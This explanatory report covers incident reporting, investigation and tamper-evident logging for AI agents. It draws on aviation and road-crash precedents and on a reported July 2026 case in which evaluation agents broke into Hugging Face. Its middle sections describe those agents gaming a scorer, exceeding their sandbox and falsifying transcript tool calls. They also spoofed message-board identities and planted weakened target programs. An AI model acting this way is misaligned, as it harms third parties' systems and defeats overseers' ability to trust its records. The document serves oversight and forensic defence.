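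They should also protect the staff's own records. Part 830 covers an airline's internal memoranda, whereas the list in Axios concerns the agent and its access. An investigator could learn from an agent's transcript how it broke into the Medicare portal, but would need the messages between the people who knew about it to learn why OpenAI waited until September to tell anyone.

### Should reports be confidential?

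SAFE promises confidential reporting but no legal protection for those who report. Under the draft, regulators and affected parties "retain their legal rights", according to *flight recorders without immunity*, a newsletter from the software company TinyFish. A company that preserved a full log for SAFE might therefore have to hand it to a victim's lawyers. TinyFish expects companies to act in their own interest and stay quiet. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. They may well want to share what they learn about other people's attacks, but a better test of the scheme will be whether a member reports that its own agent has broken into a customer's database.

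The ASRS offers only limited support for protecting companies. NASA protects a pilot who could lose a licence and livelihood over an honest mistake. It does not protect anyone after an accident, and the FAA can still punish a pilot who broke a rule deliberately. If lawmakers copied those limits, an AI company would get no protection for an attack that harmed someone or for an incident it had tried to hide.

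Australia's government has not yet settled the terms of mandatory reporting. On 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the third, that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Despite that headline, the review created no new duty and set no start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) pointed out. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties. OpenAI told the October hearing that it would support compulsory reporting.

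The same government published the review's recommendations but not its findings. The public knows about the unread email and the nine-day delay because a senator, Fatima Payman, requested the documents and Gallagher tabled them in parliament. A wholly confidential system would probably have hidden these government failures along with OpenAI's.

Lawmakers can require reports of some failures and accept voluntary, confidential reports of others. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine safety-critical industries, treats compulsory thresholds and voluntary channels as parts of one design. For AI agents, reporting should be compulsory when the agent got into someone else's system. The company should have to tell the victim and the authorities at once, and the public once the vulnerability is fixed, even if the agent did no damage. Airlines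 must likewise report a landing on a taxiway even if the taxiway was empty. Reports should be voluntary and confidential if the agent tried to leave its sandbox and failed, or if an engineer dismissed an alert that turned out to matter. Other companies would learn more that way, because companies would be afraid to report such failures publicly.

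## Who should hold the record and lead the investigation?

After a crash, the manufacturer and the airline know the aircraft best, but either may have to pay for what went wrong. Investigators need their help but can't let them write the conclusions. The conflict of interest is greater with AI agents, because one company may have built the agent, run it and kept most of the record.

### How aviation separates causes from blame

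Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), sets the international rules for accident investigation. The sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The investigation must be separate from any court case or disciplinary proceeding. The investigator in charge must have unhampered access to the wreckage and the flight recorders.

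Annex 13 also bars a country from releasing cockpit recordings, or what witnesses told investigators, unless a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to the current and future investigations. US law bars the NTSB from publishing cockpit audio, though the agency publishes the relevant parts of a transcript. Lawyers in damages suits can't use the NTSB's conclusions about the cause as evidence, but they can use its investigators' factual reports.

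This does not prevent courts from deciding who is to blame. French judges ran their own inquiry into the loss of flight 447 alongside the BEA's, and Air France and Airbus stood trial in Paris in 2022.

In the United States, the NTSB gets technical help through its party system. It invites the airline, the manufacturer, the unions and others to lend specialists, who work in groups under an NTSB investigator. The parties can't send lawyers or insurers. They may propose findings, but they don't help write the analysis, and the NTSB's board members decide the probable cause.

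Critics have long worried that manufacturers gain too much influence this way, since they supply much of the expertise on their own products. The NTSB has some control over them. In June 2024, after Boeing gave reporters non-public details of the Alaska 1282 investigation, the NTSB cut off the company's access to the information investigators were producing and barred it from questioning witnesses at the hearing. But the NTSB couldn't recover the factory's security footage from the days when workers removed the door plug, because Boeing's system had recorded over it by the time investigators wanted it.

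### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research, by contrast, had no legal power to demand access when they examined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI on 29 July to answer seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. The first six covered the models involved, their instructions, what the agents did, why they did it, whether they concealed their actions and whether they collaborated. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the design of the evaluation had contributed to the misbehaviour.

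The agreement left out some of the most important matters:

- whether the attack was part of a broader pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how training had produced the behaviour
- how well OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs worked
- the agents' earlier use of message boards in training, and their continued compromise of OpenAI's systems after 13 July.

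The three investigators took no payment, in line with METR's policy, but they used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits to have AI agents read the evidence. They could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves, so they had to ask for data. They also could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use that model either. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, and it removed some context about how the model had been trained and used. Its other comments led the investigators to change the report's structure, emphasis and tone.

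It is normal for investigators to take comments from the company, as the NTSB does from the parties to its investigations. The company's power to remove text from the report is much harder to defend. Wijk and colleagues did secure one protection, a statement at the top of their report that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where the text noted it.

They praised the access they did get and called the exercise an excellent precedent. OpenAI brought them in during its own investigation, shared unredacted transcripts and let nine researchers talk to them in some depth.

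The extra visits support their view. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit to its premises, and the investigators began with about 285 transcripts that the company had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. It invited them back twice, for six days in all, and on the last visit gave them 1,196 transcripts found by a simple search for use of the message board. To test how complete the collection was, the investigators took 100 random messages and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But OpenAI could have stopped after two days, and the published account would then have been based on the 285 transcripts.

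Critics objected to the short period under review, the narrow questions and the missing model. They also argued that investigators cannot be fully independent of a company if they depend on its goodwill for access to the next incident. This last objection would apply even if OpenAI had been generous throughout, because the investigators had no way to compel it to cooperate.

### What fuller access would involve

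On 28 July, the day before it settled terms with OpenAI, METR published a more ambitious plan. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and to have outsiders lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. Investigators would run the models involved to see whether they misbehaved again in similar situations, interview staff, and search the training data for earlier examples of the same conduct. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests removing parts of the training data and checking whether the behaviour changes. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and proposes narrower early ones to establish basic facts.

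On 14 October, METR followed this by specifying the access it wanted. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, it asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and prompt publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that METR wanted outside researchers to have much the same access to infrastructure and code, including training code, as an employee studying similar questions.

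The companies have partly moved in this direction. The table compares the terms of the July investigation with those of two later arrangements, which cover continuing evaluation rather than a single incident. The terms for Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, come from Mother Jones and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, after the July attack | METR at Anthropic, announced in October | Apollo at OpenAI, announced in November |
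|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Three people, six days | Six people, continuing | Six people, four months |
| Access | Data on request, but not the main model | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems, and staff chosen by OpenAI |
| Control over publication | OpenAI could redact anything non-public | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but not veto findings, and METR may dispute the redactions publicly | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

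One of Apollo's terms gives OpenAI a say over how its own employees' evidence is used. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Aviation, by contrast, protects witnesses' statements from outsiders so that people will speak freely to investigators, who can still use what they hear.

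Better terms on redaction don't solve everything. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied on a single internal document. Under Anthropic's older arrangement, the company could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing. On 5 November, after four researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR published a far more thorough report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the METR report's most important evidence because it could have helped competitors. Anthropic's reason may have been good, but readers had to take the central finding largely on trust.

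### When the manufacturer has the data

Two road accidents show what can happen when investigators depend on the manufacturer for the record.

In April 2019 a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was standing beside the parked car, and seriously injured her companion. Within minutes, the Tesla sent video and other crash data to the company's servers and deleted its own copy. In the resulting lawsuit, *Benavides v. Tesla*, Tesla maintained that it did not have the data. A forensic expert for the plaintiffs examined the car's computer and found evidence of the upload, and Tesla then located the file.

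Tesla's lawyers admitted the company had been clumsy but denied it had hidden anything. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for the crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages. The verdict concerned Autopilot's design and Tesla's warnings, so it did not settle whether anyone had deliberately withheld the data.

The second case involved Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise had all of this on video. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said the footage it first saw ended when the car stopped, but Cruise said it had shown the DMV the whole recording.

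A law firm hired by Cruise reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met with regulators the day after the crash. Staff had planned to rely on the video to show the dragging and did not point it out, but a poor internet connection interfered with the playback. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. In a consent order in September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. That November, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and accepted a $500,000 fine.

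In *Benavides* the plaintiffs could challenge Tesla's account because they could examine the wrecked car. Someone harmed by an AI agent may have nothing similar to examine, since the agent ran on the company's servers. Hugging Face had its own logs, but they could not show the agents' instructions or reasoning.

Cruise's fines were small for a company of its size. It was hurt more when the DMV suspended its permits to run driverless cars in California three weeks after the crash. AI companies don't generally need a permit to test an agent internally, so a regulator that received an incomplete account would have much less leverage.

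### Company custody with a duty to preserve

The simplest option is to leave the record with the company and forbid it from destroying evidence after an incident. This is close to what OpenAI and Anthropic do now, except that preserving evidence would be a legal duty, with penalties for breaching it.

Some outside researchers support letting the company hold the record while evaluators work inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because it arose much earlier in development. An evaluator already working there would also know which records existed before anyone had a reason to get rid of them.

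Company custody is the least burdensome option because trade secrets stay where they are and customers' messages don't pass to another organisation. It also gives companies the least reason to cut back on logging. But outsiders can't easily tell when something is missing from the record. Tesla would have had a duty to preserve its crash data, for example, but the plaintiffs still needed an expert to show that the file had existed.

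### Deposit with a third party

A company could instead give a copy of its logs to an independent body, which would release them only to an authorised investigator or a court. NASA has a similar role in the ASRS, and the outside adjudicator that Chan and colleagues suggested would fit well with this arrangement.

Depositing every log continuously would be a mistake. The Consolidated Audit Trail is expensive even though share orders are far more uniform than agents' logs, which contain free text, code and other people's emails. A depository holding several companies' logs would also be an obvious target for thieves. Even a careful organisation can have security incidents. METR's *Updates* discloses two at METR in 2026, including the theft of a key to publicly available models, although METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Companies would also have a strong reason to log less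 if everything they logged went to an outsider.

Depositing records only after an incident makes more sense. A company would have to deposit a sealed copy within days of discovering that its agent had entered someone else's system. Storage would cost little, and the depository would hold far less private data. In the Tesla case, a sealed copy made just after the crash would have prevented the argument over whether the file existed. But the company would still choose what to deposit, so someone would need the power to check the deposit against the company's systems.

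### A public board with power to compel evidence

Ben Shneiderman, who later worked with Falco on the proposal for independent audits, called in 2016 for a National Algorithms Safety Board, modeled partly on the NTSB. Such a board could demand logs, question staff and publish its conclusions without the company's consent. It would also choose its own cases and investigators. OpenAI and Anthropic now choose who reviews them, as CNA notes.

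The United States has already tried a weaker version of such a board for cybersecurity. The Cyber Safety Review Board, set up in 2022, had members from government and industry but no power to issue subpoenas. It still produced a severely critical report on an intrusion into Microsoft's email service, with Microsoft's cooperation. In January 2025, the new administration dismissed the board's members while they were investigating the Chinese hacking of American telephone companies. An AI board would need a basis in statute and members with fixed terms, as the NTSB has, or an administration could dismiss it just as abruptly.

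It would also be the most expensive option. The NTSB costs about $140 million a year and employs roughly 400 people, though it covers railways, ships, roads and pipelines as well as aircraft. An AI board could start much smaller, but hiring qualified people might be harder than raising the money. METR had secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, but its chief executive told Business Insider that it was struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

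Companies would worry most about trade secrets. The NTSB's statute offers a workable compromise. The board can see confidential business information but can publish it only in limited circumstances, such as to protect health and safety, and only after hearing the owner's objections. The board therefore decides what to publish, whereas at OpenAI the company decides. Users' conversations would need stronger protection. The board should be able to read those relevant to an incident, but it should not be able to give them to the police or a litigant without a court order.

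In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), one of the three investigators at OpenAI, says she thinks talk of auditing and verification is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She wants the evidence made public. Her objection applies most to a board that certifies systems as safe. An incident board would begin with more ordinary facts, such as which commands the agents ran and what the staff knew and when. It could also put the factual evidence in a public file, as the NTSB does, so that other researchers could test the board's reasoning.

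Compulsory access could make companies less willing to keep records. If a board can demand every log but no law requires companies to keep logs, the company that recorded most carefully will give its critics the most material. The power to compel evidence should therefore come with a duty to record and some version of Annex 13's protections, adapted to the people involved. Unlike a pilot, an agent can't be fired or prosecuted, but the engineer who dismissed an alert can be fired, so employees' statements to investigators need the most protection.

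The strongest arrangement would combine all three options. Companies would keep their everyday logs, deposit a sealed copy after a serious incident and answer to a public board that could check whether the copy was complete. The developer would be a party to the investigation, because nobody else could explain its systems as quickly, and groups such as METR could lend the board specialists. METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, documented 44 incidents in which agents had acted against their users' intentions, but a board with a small staff might manage only a few full investigations a year. It should start with cases in which an agent broke into another organisation's systems, since the victim can't obtain the developer's records on its own.

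## What happens when an agent can alter its own record?

A public board with the power to demand every log could still receive a misleading one if the agent had changed it first. The comparison with aviation only partly applies here. Aircraft recorders sometimes stop before a crash, and investigators have suspected a pilot of stopping one on purpose, but a crew has no practical way to make a recorder show a flight that did not happen.

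### Recorders that stopped too early

SilkAir flight 185, a Boeing 737 flying from Jakarta to Singapore, dived from 35,000 feet into a river in Sumatra on 19 December 1997, killing all 104 people on board. Flight Safety Foundation (2001) reports that the weather was good and the crew had not declared an emergency. Both recorders had stopped before the descent began, the voice recorder several minutes before the data recorder, so neither could show how the dive started.

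The Indonesian committee that led the investigation reported three years later that it could explain neither the dive nor the stopped recorders. The NTSB, which had taken part in the investigation, disagreed. In a letter quoted by Aviation Safety Network, it ruled out a mechanical cause and concluded that "the accident can be explained by intentional pilot action". FlightGlobal reported at the time that the NTSB considered the descent consistent with somebody manually holding the nose down. According to CBS News, the NTSB also pointed to the captain's debts from financial speculation and his disputes with the airline's managers. Singapore's police looked for a motive too, but found no evidence of one, or of suicidal tendencies, in any member of the crew, according to a 2001 judgment of the Singapore High Court.

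The gap in the recordings therefore became part of the dispute. The NTSB thought somebody had disconnected the voice recorder, which was consistent with a deliberate crash, while the Indonesian committee also could not explain why the recorder had stopped.

A gap in a record can also be accidental. Jeju Air flight 2216, another Boeing 737, landed on its belly at Muan in South Korea on 29 December 2024, ran off the runway and hit an embankment, killing 179 of the 181 people on board. Its recorders had stopped about four minutes earlier, probably because the aircraft lost electrical power after striking birds. Investigators had no recording of the crew's last decisions, the same result as if a pilot had switched the recorders off.

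Pilots can stop a flight recorder by pulling its circuit breaker, and they may have good reason to. The crew of Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 were supposed to pull theirs to save the recording. But pulling the breaker only cuts the power. The data recorder takes its values from sensors and systems throughout the aircraft, and pilots can't enter a false altitude from the cockpit. A dishonest crew can normally do no more than leave a gap, which investigators will notice even if they can't agree on what it means.

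### What the agents did to their transcripts

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 went further in altering their own record than any flight crew could. Wijk and colleagues examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI's 20 July copy of the message board. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had AI agents search all of them for signs of tampering, then followed up on the results.

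At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified tool calls, in which the recorded command or result differed from what had happened. In one, the agent appears to tell the computer to print "REAL", but the result reads "SPOOFTEST". In another test, the transcript shows a command that should have created a file, followed by a suitable result, but the file did not exist.

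On 9 July the agents could add false text to the beginning of a genuine result, and at least 30 had tampered with a tool call by the end of that day. On 11 July they learned to hide the genuine result, and within hours they could make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. At least a dozen agents helped develop these techniques and nearly a hundred reproduced them, because those that made progress shared it on the message board. One agent, which coordinated hundreds of others, devoted more than 15% of its assignments to tampering with transcripts.

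All the falsified tool calls that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests. The researchers also looked for subtler falsifications and for agents that had falsified many calls to achieve something, but found neither. Many agents had tried to rewrite an earlier entry in their transcripts, but the researchers found none that had succeeded. They could not rule out having missed such cases, because a good falsification is hard to find.

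The 7% figure is a minimum for an unusual group. Almost all of these agents had used a message board where others were handing out ready-made falsification tools. The figure does not apply to the rest of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched in the same evaluation.

The investigators also almost missed the falsified calls. An earlier search for deception did not find them, and follow-up work uncovered them only on the third visit to OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did the searching, had also powered about 5% of the attacking agents. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have detected any.

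### Why the agents did it

The agents tried to fool an automated scorer. Perhaps 30 to 40% of the programs in the evaluation were impossible to break into by the required route. Agents stuck on these soon worked out how to calculate the hidden codes without breaking into anything. But they had read the research paper describing the evaluation and concluded from it that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject any code obtained in the wrong way. So they looked for ways to make their transcripts show a legitimate break-in.

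OpenAI's scorer did not check transcripts. According to Wijk and colleagues, an agent could have earned a perfect score just by submitting the calculated code, so the agents were working to defeat a check that did not exist.

In every case the investigators saw, the agents' reasoning about tampering concerned the scorer, not human readers. This makes the episode less sinister, but a transcript falsified to fool a scorer would also mislead a human investigator.

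A company that grades or rewards agents based on their logs gives them a reason to corrupt the evidence it would need after an accident. The agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts, and some falsified them in response. Pilots' unions had a similar fear, that crews would talk less freely if they expected an employer to listen.

The agents falsified results in the transcript, but a search found no attempts to manipulate the chain of thought. One agent wondered whether its thoughts were logged at all. The reasoning next to a falsified result could therefore reveal the falsification. After the "SPOOFTEST" result, for example, the agent noted with excitement that the trick had worked. Investigators can't count on an agent being this open if it knows people will read its reasoning.

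### Four kinds of damage

A falsified tool call is only one way to damage a record. The invented case of the deleted customer table shows how four kinds of damage would lead an investigator to different mistakes:

| Damage | What is wrong with the log | What an investigator might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Missing record | It ends at 14:02:31, before the deletion | Something happened after that, but nobody knows what |
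| False record | It shows the agent counting rows at 14:02:44, when the agent was really deleting the table | Somebody else deleted the table |
| Altered past record | The engineer's request, correct when the harness stored it, now refers to the production database | The engineer asked for the deletion |
| Changed environment | Every entry is accurate, but the agent had earlier rewritten purge.py and kept its name | The approved script was faulty |

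All four either happened in July or were among the agents' aims.

Tampering was risky for the agents because a mistake could disable the system that carried out their tool calls. One transcript ends about 22 seconds after the agent first falsified a call, probably because the agent had crashed its own run. OpenAI itself caused a bigger loss of records on 6 July, when it replaced the package server with a fresh copy while closing a security hole. It told the investigators that this erased every message on the board that agents had been using there. The repair was necessary, but a copy of the old server would have preserved evidence of how the agents behaved before the attack.

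Besides the falsified tool calls, any agent could post on the message board under any name, so anyone who relied on the names alone could have blamed the wrong agent. On 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another and set off an unwanted action. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, but by the end of that day only 429 of roughly 63,000 messages carried a valid signature. The agents also left false descriptions in Hugging Face's systems. For example, one submitted a malicious code change with a title that described it as routine diagnostics.

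An agent that had already seen its calculated code wanted to remove the evidence from its transcript. False results could not do this because the code was in an existing entry. Agents often edited or deleted the log files they could reach, but this did not affect the transcripts, which OpenAI had recorded by a different mechanism. The agents usually suspected this, and some tried anyway in case it helped. They also tried to edit or delete messages on the board, but the investigators saw no attempt succeed.

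Damage to earlier log entries would be especially hard to notice. An investigator who suspects an agent will read its later actions carefully but has less reason to doubt an entry the harness stored before anything went wrong.

Agents built versions of the programs they were supposed to break into, with added weaknesses, and placed them in the package server's store so that the evaluation would load one in place of the real program. Wijk and colleagues never saw this substitution succeed. If it had, the transcript would have accurately recorded an agent breaking into its target by the approved route. Checking the transcript for signs of editing would not have exposed the deception, because the agent had tampered with the target instead.

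Aviation has an accidental version of this problem. The recorder on Air France 447 accurately stored false airspeeds, and investigators identified them because other measurements disagreed. Someone investigating an agent needs a similar second measurement, such as a fingerprint of the program the agent attacked, to compare with the original program's fingerprint.

### Losses that nobody intended

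The transcripts would have been incomplete even if every agent had been honest. Each agent ran in a container, a closed-off software environment, and some containers reset during the evaluation, which removed the agent's most recent activity from its transcript. Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets erased the record of 3 to 4% of what the agents did after finding the message board. An unknown share of the transcripts also ended while the agent was still running.

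The investigators sampled 100 messages from the board and traced 93 to the exact action that sent them. For six more they identified the likely agent but not the action, and for one they found no agent. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The board was also an incomplete record, because agents communicated in other places, though apparently much less, and about 1,400 of the nearly 5,900 files that the investigators identified on the board were incomplete or corrupted.

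None of the transcripts gave times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them within the time and computing power available, so the investigators estimated them. They found moments when an agent had seen the correct time, for instance by asking the computer for the date, and spaced the actions between those moments evenly. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and predicted each from its neighbours. Half of the predictions were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was wrong by about nine hours. Known times tend to come in clusters, so the test is weaker evidence of the method's accuracy over long stretches without any.

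An error of a few minutes in the estimated time of an action can change which agent appears to have started a practice. At least three agents seem to have falsified tool calls shortly before the agent whose demonstration spread the practice. Wijk and colleagues could not tell why other agents had not copied the earlier ones, but they suggest, as one possible explanation, that the estimated times were wrong.

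Ordinary gaps can also hide tampering. Before an agent could falsify a tool call, it had to take steps visible in its own transcript. In a complete transcript, a reader could find those steps and distrust the tool calls that came after them. But most of the transcripts were missing at least a little activity, and a reset could have removed exactly those steps. An investigator should therefore check what follows a gap, even when the gap has an innocent cause.

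### How Hugging Face rebuilt the attack

Hugging Face had no transcripts, but unlike OpenAI, it had a record of what the agents had done to Hugging Face's systems. According to a summary of its technical timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

The agents had taken over a sandbox belonging to a customer of another company and used it as a base. While driving them out, Hugging Face retrieved some of the logs they had left there. It matched these with logs from its own platform to compare commands sent from the sandbox with their effects on its machines. The agents had encrypted much of what they sent, and Hugging Face used AI models to decode most of it. In July, Hugging Face reported that it had first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests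 because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, on its own computers.

The sandbox's logs also covered earlier activity. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the first recovered action dates from early on 9 July, but the agents did not enter Hugging Face's production systems until 11 July. Hugging Face's own logs could have shown little of those two days of preparation.

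The detail in the logs mattered as much as their quantity. Adrien Carreira, who worked on the timeline at Hugging Face, told Fortune (2026) that every destructive command the agents sent to its cloud services used a setting that simulates the action without performing it. A log that stored only command names would have made the agents look destructive. Most of the 17,600 actions also failed, which a list of requests without results would not have shown.

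### What a second source can and cannot repair

A second source is most useful against missing and false records. If an agent's transcript shows a harmless command at the moment another company's server logs a break-in, the transcript is probably false. If the transcript has a gap, the server's log may fill part of it. People can also detect changes to a past record if someone else kept a copy of the original.

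But the second source has to be out of the agent's reach, and Hugging Face's sources only partly met that condition. The agents had administrator control of the outside sandbox, so they could have changed its logs before Hugging Face retrieved them. They also gained control of some of Hugging Face's own machines. An action that appears in both sets of logs is well supported, because an agent would have had to falsify both in the same way. Much of the preparation before 11 July is known from the sandbox's logs alone, and Hugging Face recovered only some of those.

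Another company's logs also can't show an agent's reasons. Hugging Face inferred from the intruder's actions that it wanted to steal the evaluation's solutions. Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' reasoning, and they had it classified for 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. About 60% mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, and roughly 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully, and the two motives often overlapped. Still, Hugging Face had identified the less common motive as the main one. Its summary also describes the intruder as a single agent, when there were about 700.

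Both of the main datasets that Wijk and colleagues used came from OpenAI, so their search for subtle falsification relied mostly on the transcripts' own contents. Comparing the transcripts with Hugging Face's platform logs would be a more rigorous test. Investigators would have to match each command by content as well as time, because the recovered actions average nearly three a minute over the whole period and the transcripts' times are only estimates.

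Even a perfect match would cover only what reached Hugging Face. Most of the falsified tool calls were experiments inside OpenAI's systems, where no outside company kept a log. For those, investigators depend on whatever OpenAI recorded that the agents could not alter.

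## Can a log be put beyond an agent's reach?

An aircraft's data recorder sits in an armoured box that the crew can't open in flight. An agent's log is only data, and anyone with enough access to the computer that stores it can rewrite it without leaving a visible mark. Engineers therefore have to protect the log by controlling where it is stored, who can write to it and who can check it.

### The software version of the armoured box

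An agent that takes over its sandbox also takes over any recorder running inside it. The recorder should therefore run on a separate machine, or at least under an account the agent can't use, at a point that every command and result has to pass through. Later protection can't make up for a bad recording point. In July, some of the commands and results that OpenAI's agents falsified were already false when they reached the transcript, so securing the transcript afterward wouldn't have corrected them.

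The recorder should send each entry to another machine immediately after writing it. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) studies a machine that keeps its own log and that an attacker may take over. An earlier version of the paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, points out that nothing can protect entries written after a takeover, because the attacker then controls what the machine writes. Entries already sent to another machine are safe. If the owner expects a takeover as often as once a minute, the machine should send its entries at least once or twice a minute.

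The invented agent deleted the customer table in nine seconds, and there is rarely a reason to wait even that long before copying a log entry to another machine. An agent that uses a model on a provider's servers has to send each tool result there before it can take its next step, so a copy can go to the log server at the same time. The connection to the log should carry data in one direction only, as Winfield's draft standard for robots requires. Otherwise agents could use the log server to exchange messages, as they did with the package server in July.

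The machine that receives the entries should let the recorder add to the log but not change or delete anything. Schneier and Kelsey note that cryptography can reveal a deletion but can't prevent one, and that prevention requires something like a write-once disc or a paper printout. They mention Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. Cloud companies sell storage that blocks deletions for a set period, but software enforces the block and an administrator may be able to lift it, so the administrator's login details should not be kept on any machine an agent might reach.

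The agent also must not be able to obtain the key that the recorder uses to authenticate entries. Schneier and Kelsey limit the harm from a stolen key by changing the key after every entry. The machine uses a one-way function to calculate a new key from the old one, then erases the old one. An intruder who seizes the machine at 14:02:44 can forge entries from then on, but can't recover the key used at 14:02:31.

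### A chain that reveals changes

Those measures protect the log mainly from the agent. An investigator may also distrust the company that holds the log or suspect that someone changed it months later, and hash chains help with both problems.

A hash is a short fingerprint of some data. SHA-256, a common hash function, always returns 64 characters, whether its input is one word or a whole library. The same input always gives the same hash, while a change of one letter gives a completely different one. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

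h_i = H(h_(i-1) || m_i)

Here m_i is the log entry, h_(i-1) is the previous hash, || means joining the two end to end, and H is the hash function. The first entry uses an agreed starting value. Because each hash feeds into the next, the last hash depends on every entry in the log.

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) used this kind of linking to prove when a document existed. It compared the method to a scientist's laboratory notebook, where the pages are numbered and sewn in, so it is hard to remove or insert one unnoticed.

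Real hashes are too long to calculate by hand, so this example uses a toy function. It multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number of letters in the entry and keeps the last three digits. The starting value is 000, so the first hash is 7 × 0 + 33 = 033 and the second is 7 × 33 + 28 = 259. The entries are shortened versions of four from the deleted-table log:

| Entry | Letters | Original hash | Hash if "drop" becomes "count" | Hash if the second entry is gone |
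|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settings file names production server | 33 | 033 | 033 | 033 |
| Agent asks to drop customer table | 28 | 259 | 260 | – |
| Filter approves script | 20 | 833 | 840 | 251 |
| Customer table gone | 17 | 848 | 897 | 774 |

Suppose the agent changes "drop" to "count" in the second entry, so that the request looks harmless, but leaves the stored hashes alone. Anyone who recalculates the chain gets 260 where the log has 259. If the agent corrects that hash too, the third hash no longer matches, because it should now be 840. To hide the change, the agent has to recalculate every hash from the second entry to the end.

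The toy function is useless in practice because the agent could change "drop" to "read" without changing the number of letters, and every hash would stay the same. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

### An unaltered log may still be incomplete

An agent that can write to the whole log can delete the second entry and recalculate the chain. The hashes would then be 033, 251 and 774. Each matches its entry and the hash before it, so the log passes the check, and nothing in it shows that it once had four entries.

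*Halo-record*, a Help Net Security article about an open-source package that keeps hash-chained logs of agents' actions, describes this gap and the usual way to close it. A witness, a party outside the operator's control, regularly stores the number of entries and the latest hash. If the witness had stored "4 entries, 848" after the table disappeared, the shortened log would fail the check because it has 3 entries and ends in 774. The agent could restore the count by inserting a harmless entry, but the final hash would still be wrong. For example, it would be 897 with the "count" version of the second entry.

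The witness never receives the entries, so users' messages stay private. It can show that somebody changed the log, but recovering a missing entry requires a full copy.

An agent can still rewrite any entries made since the recorder's last report to the witness. Suppose that report came at 14:02:31, when the log had one entry and the hash was 033. All three versions of the log begin with that entry and hash, so the witness would accept any of them.

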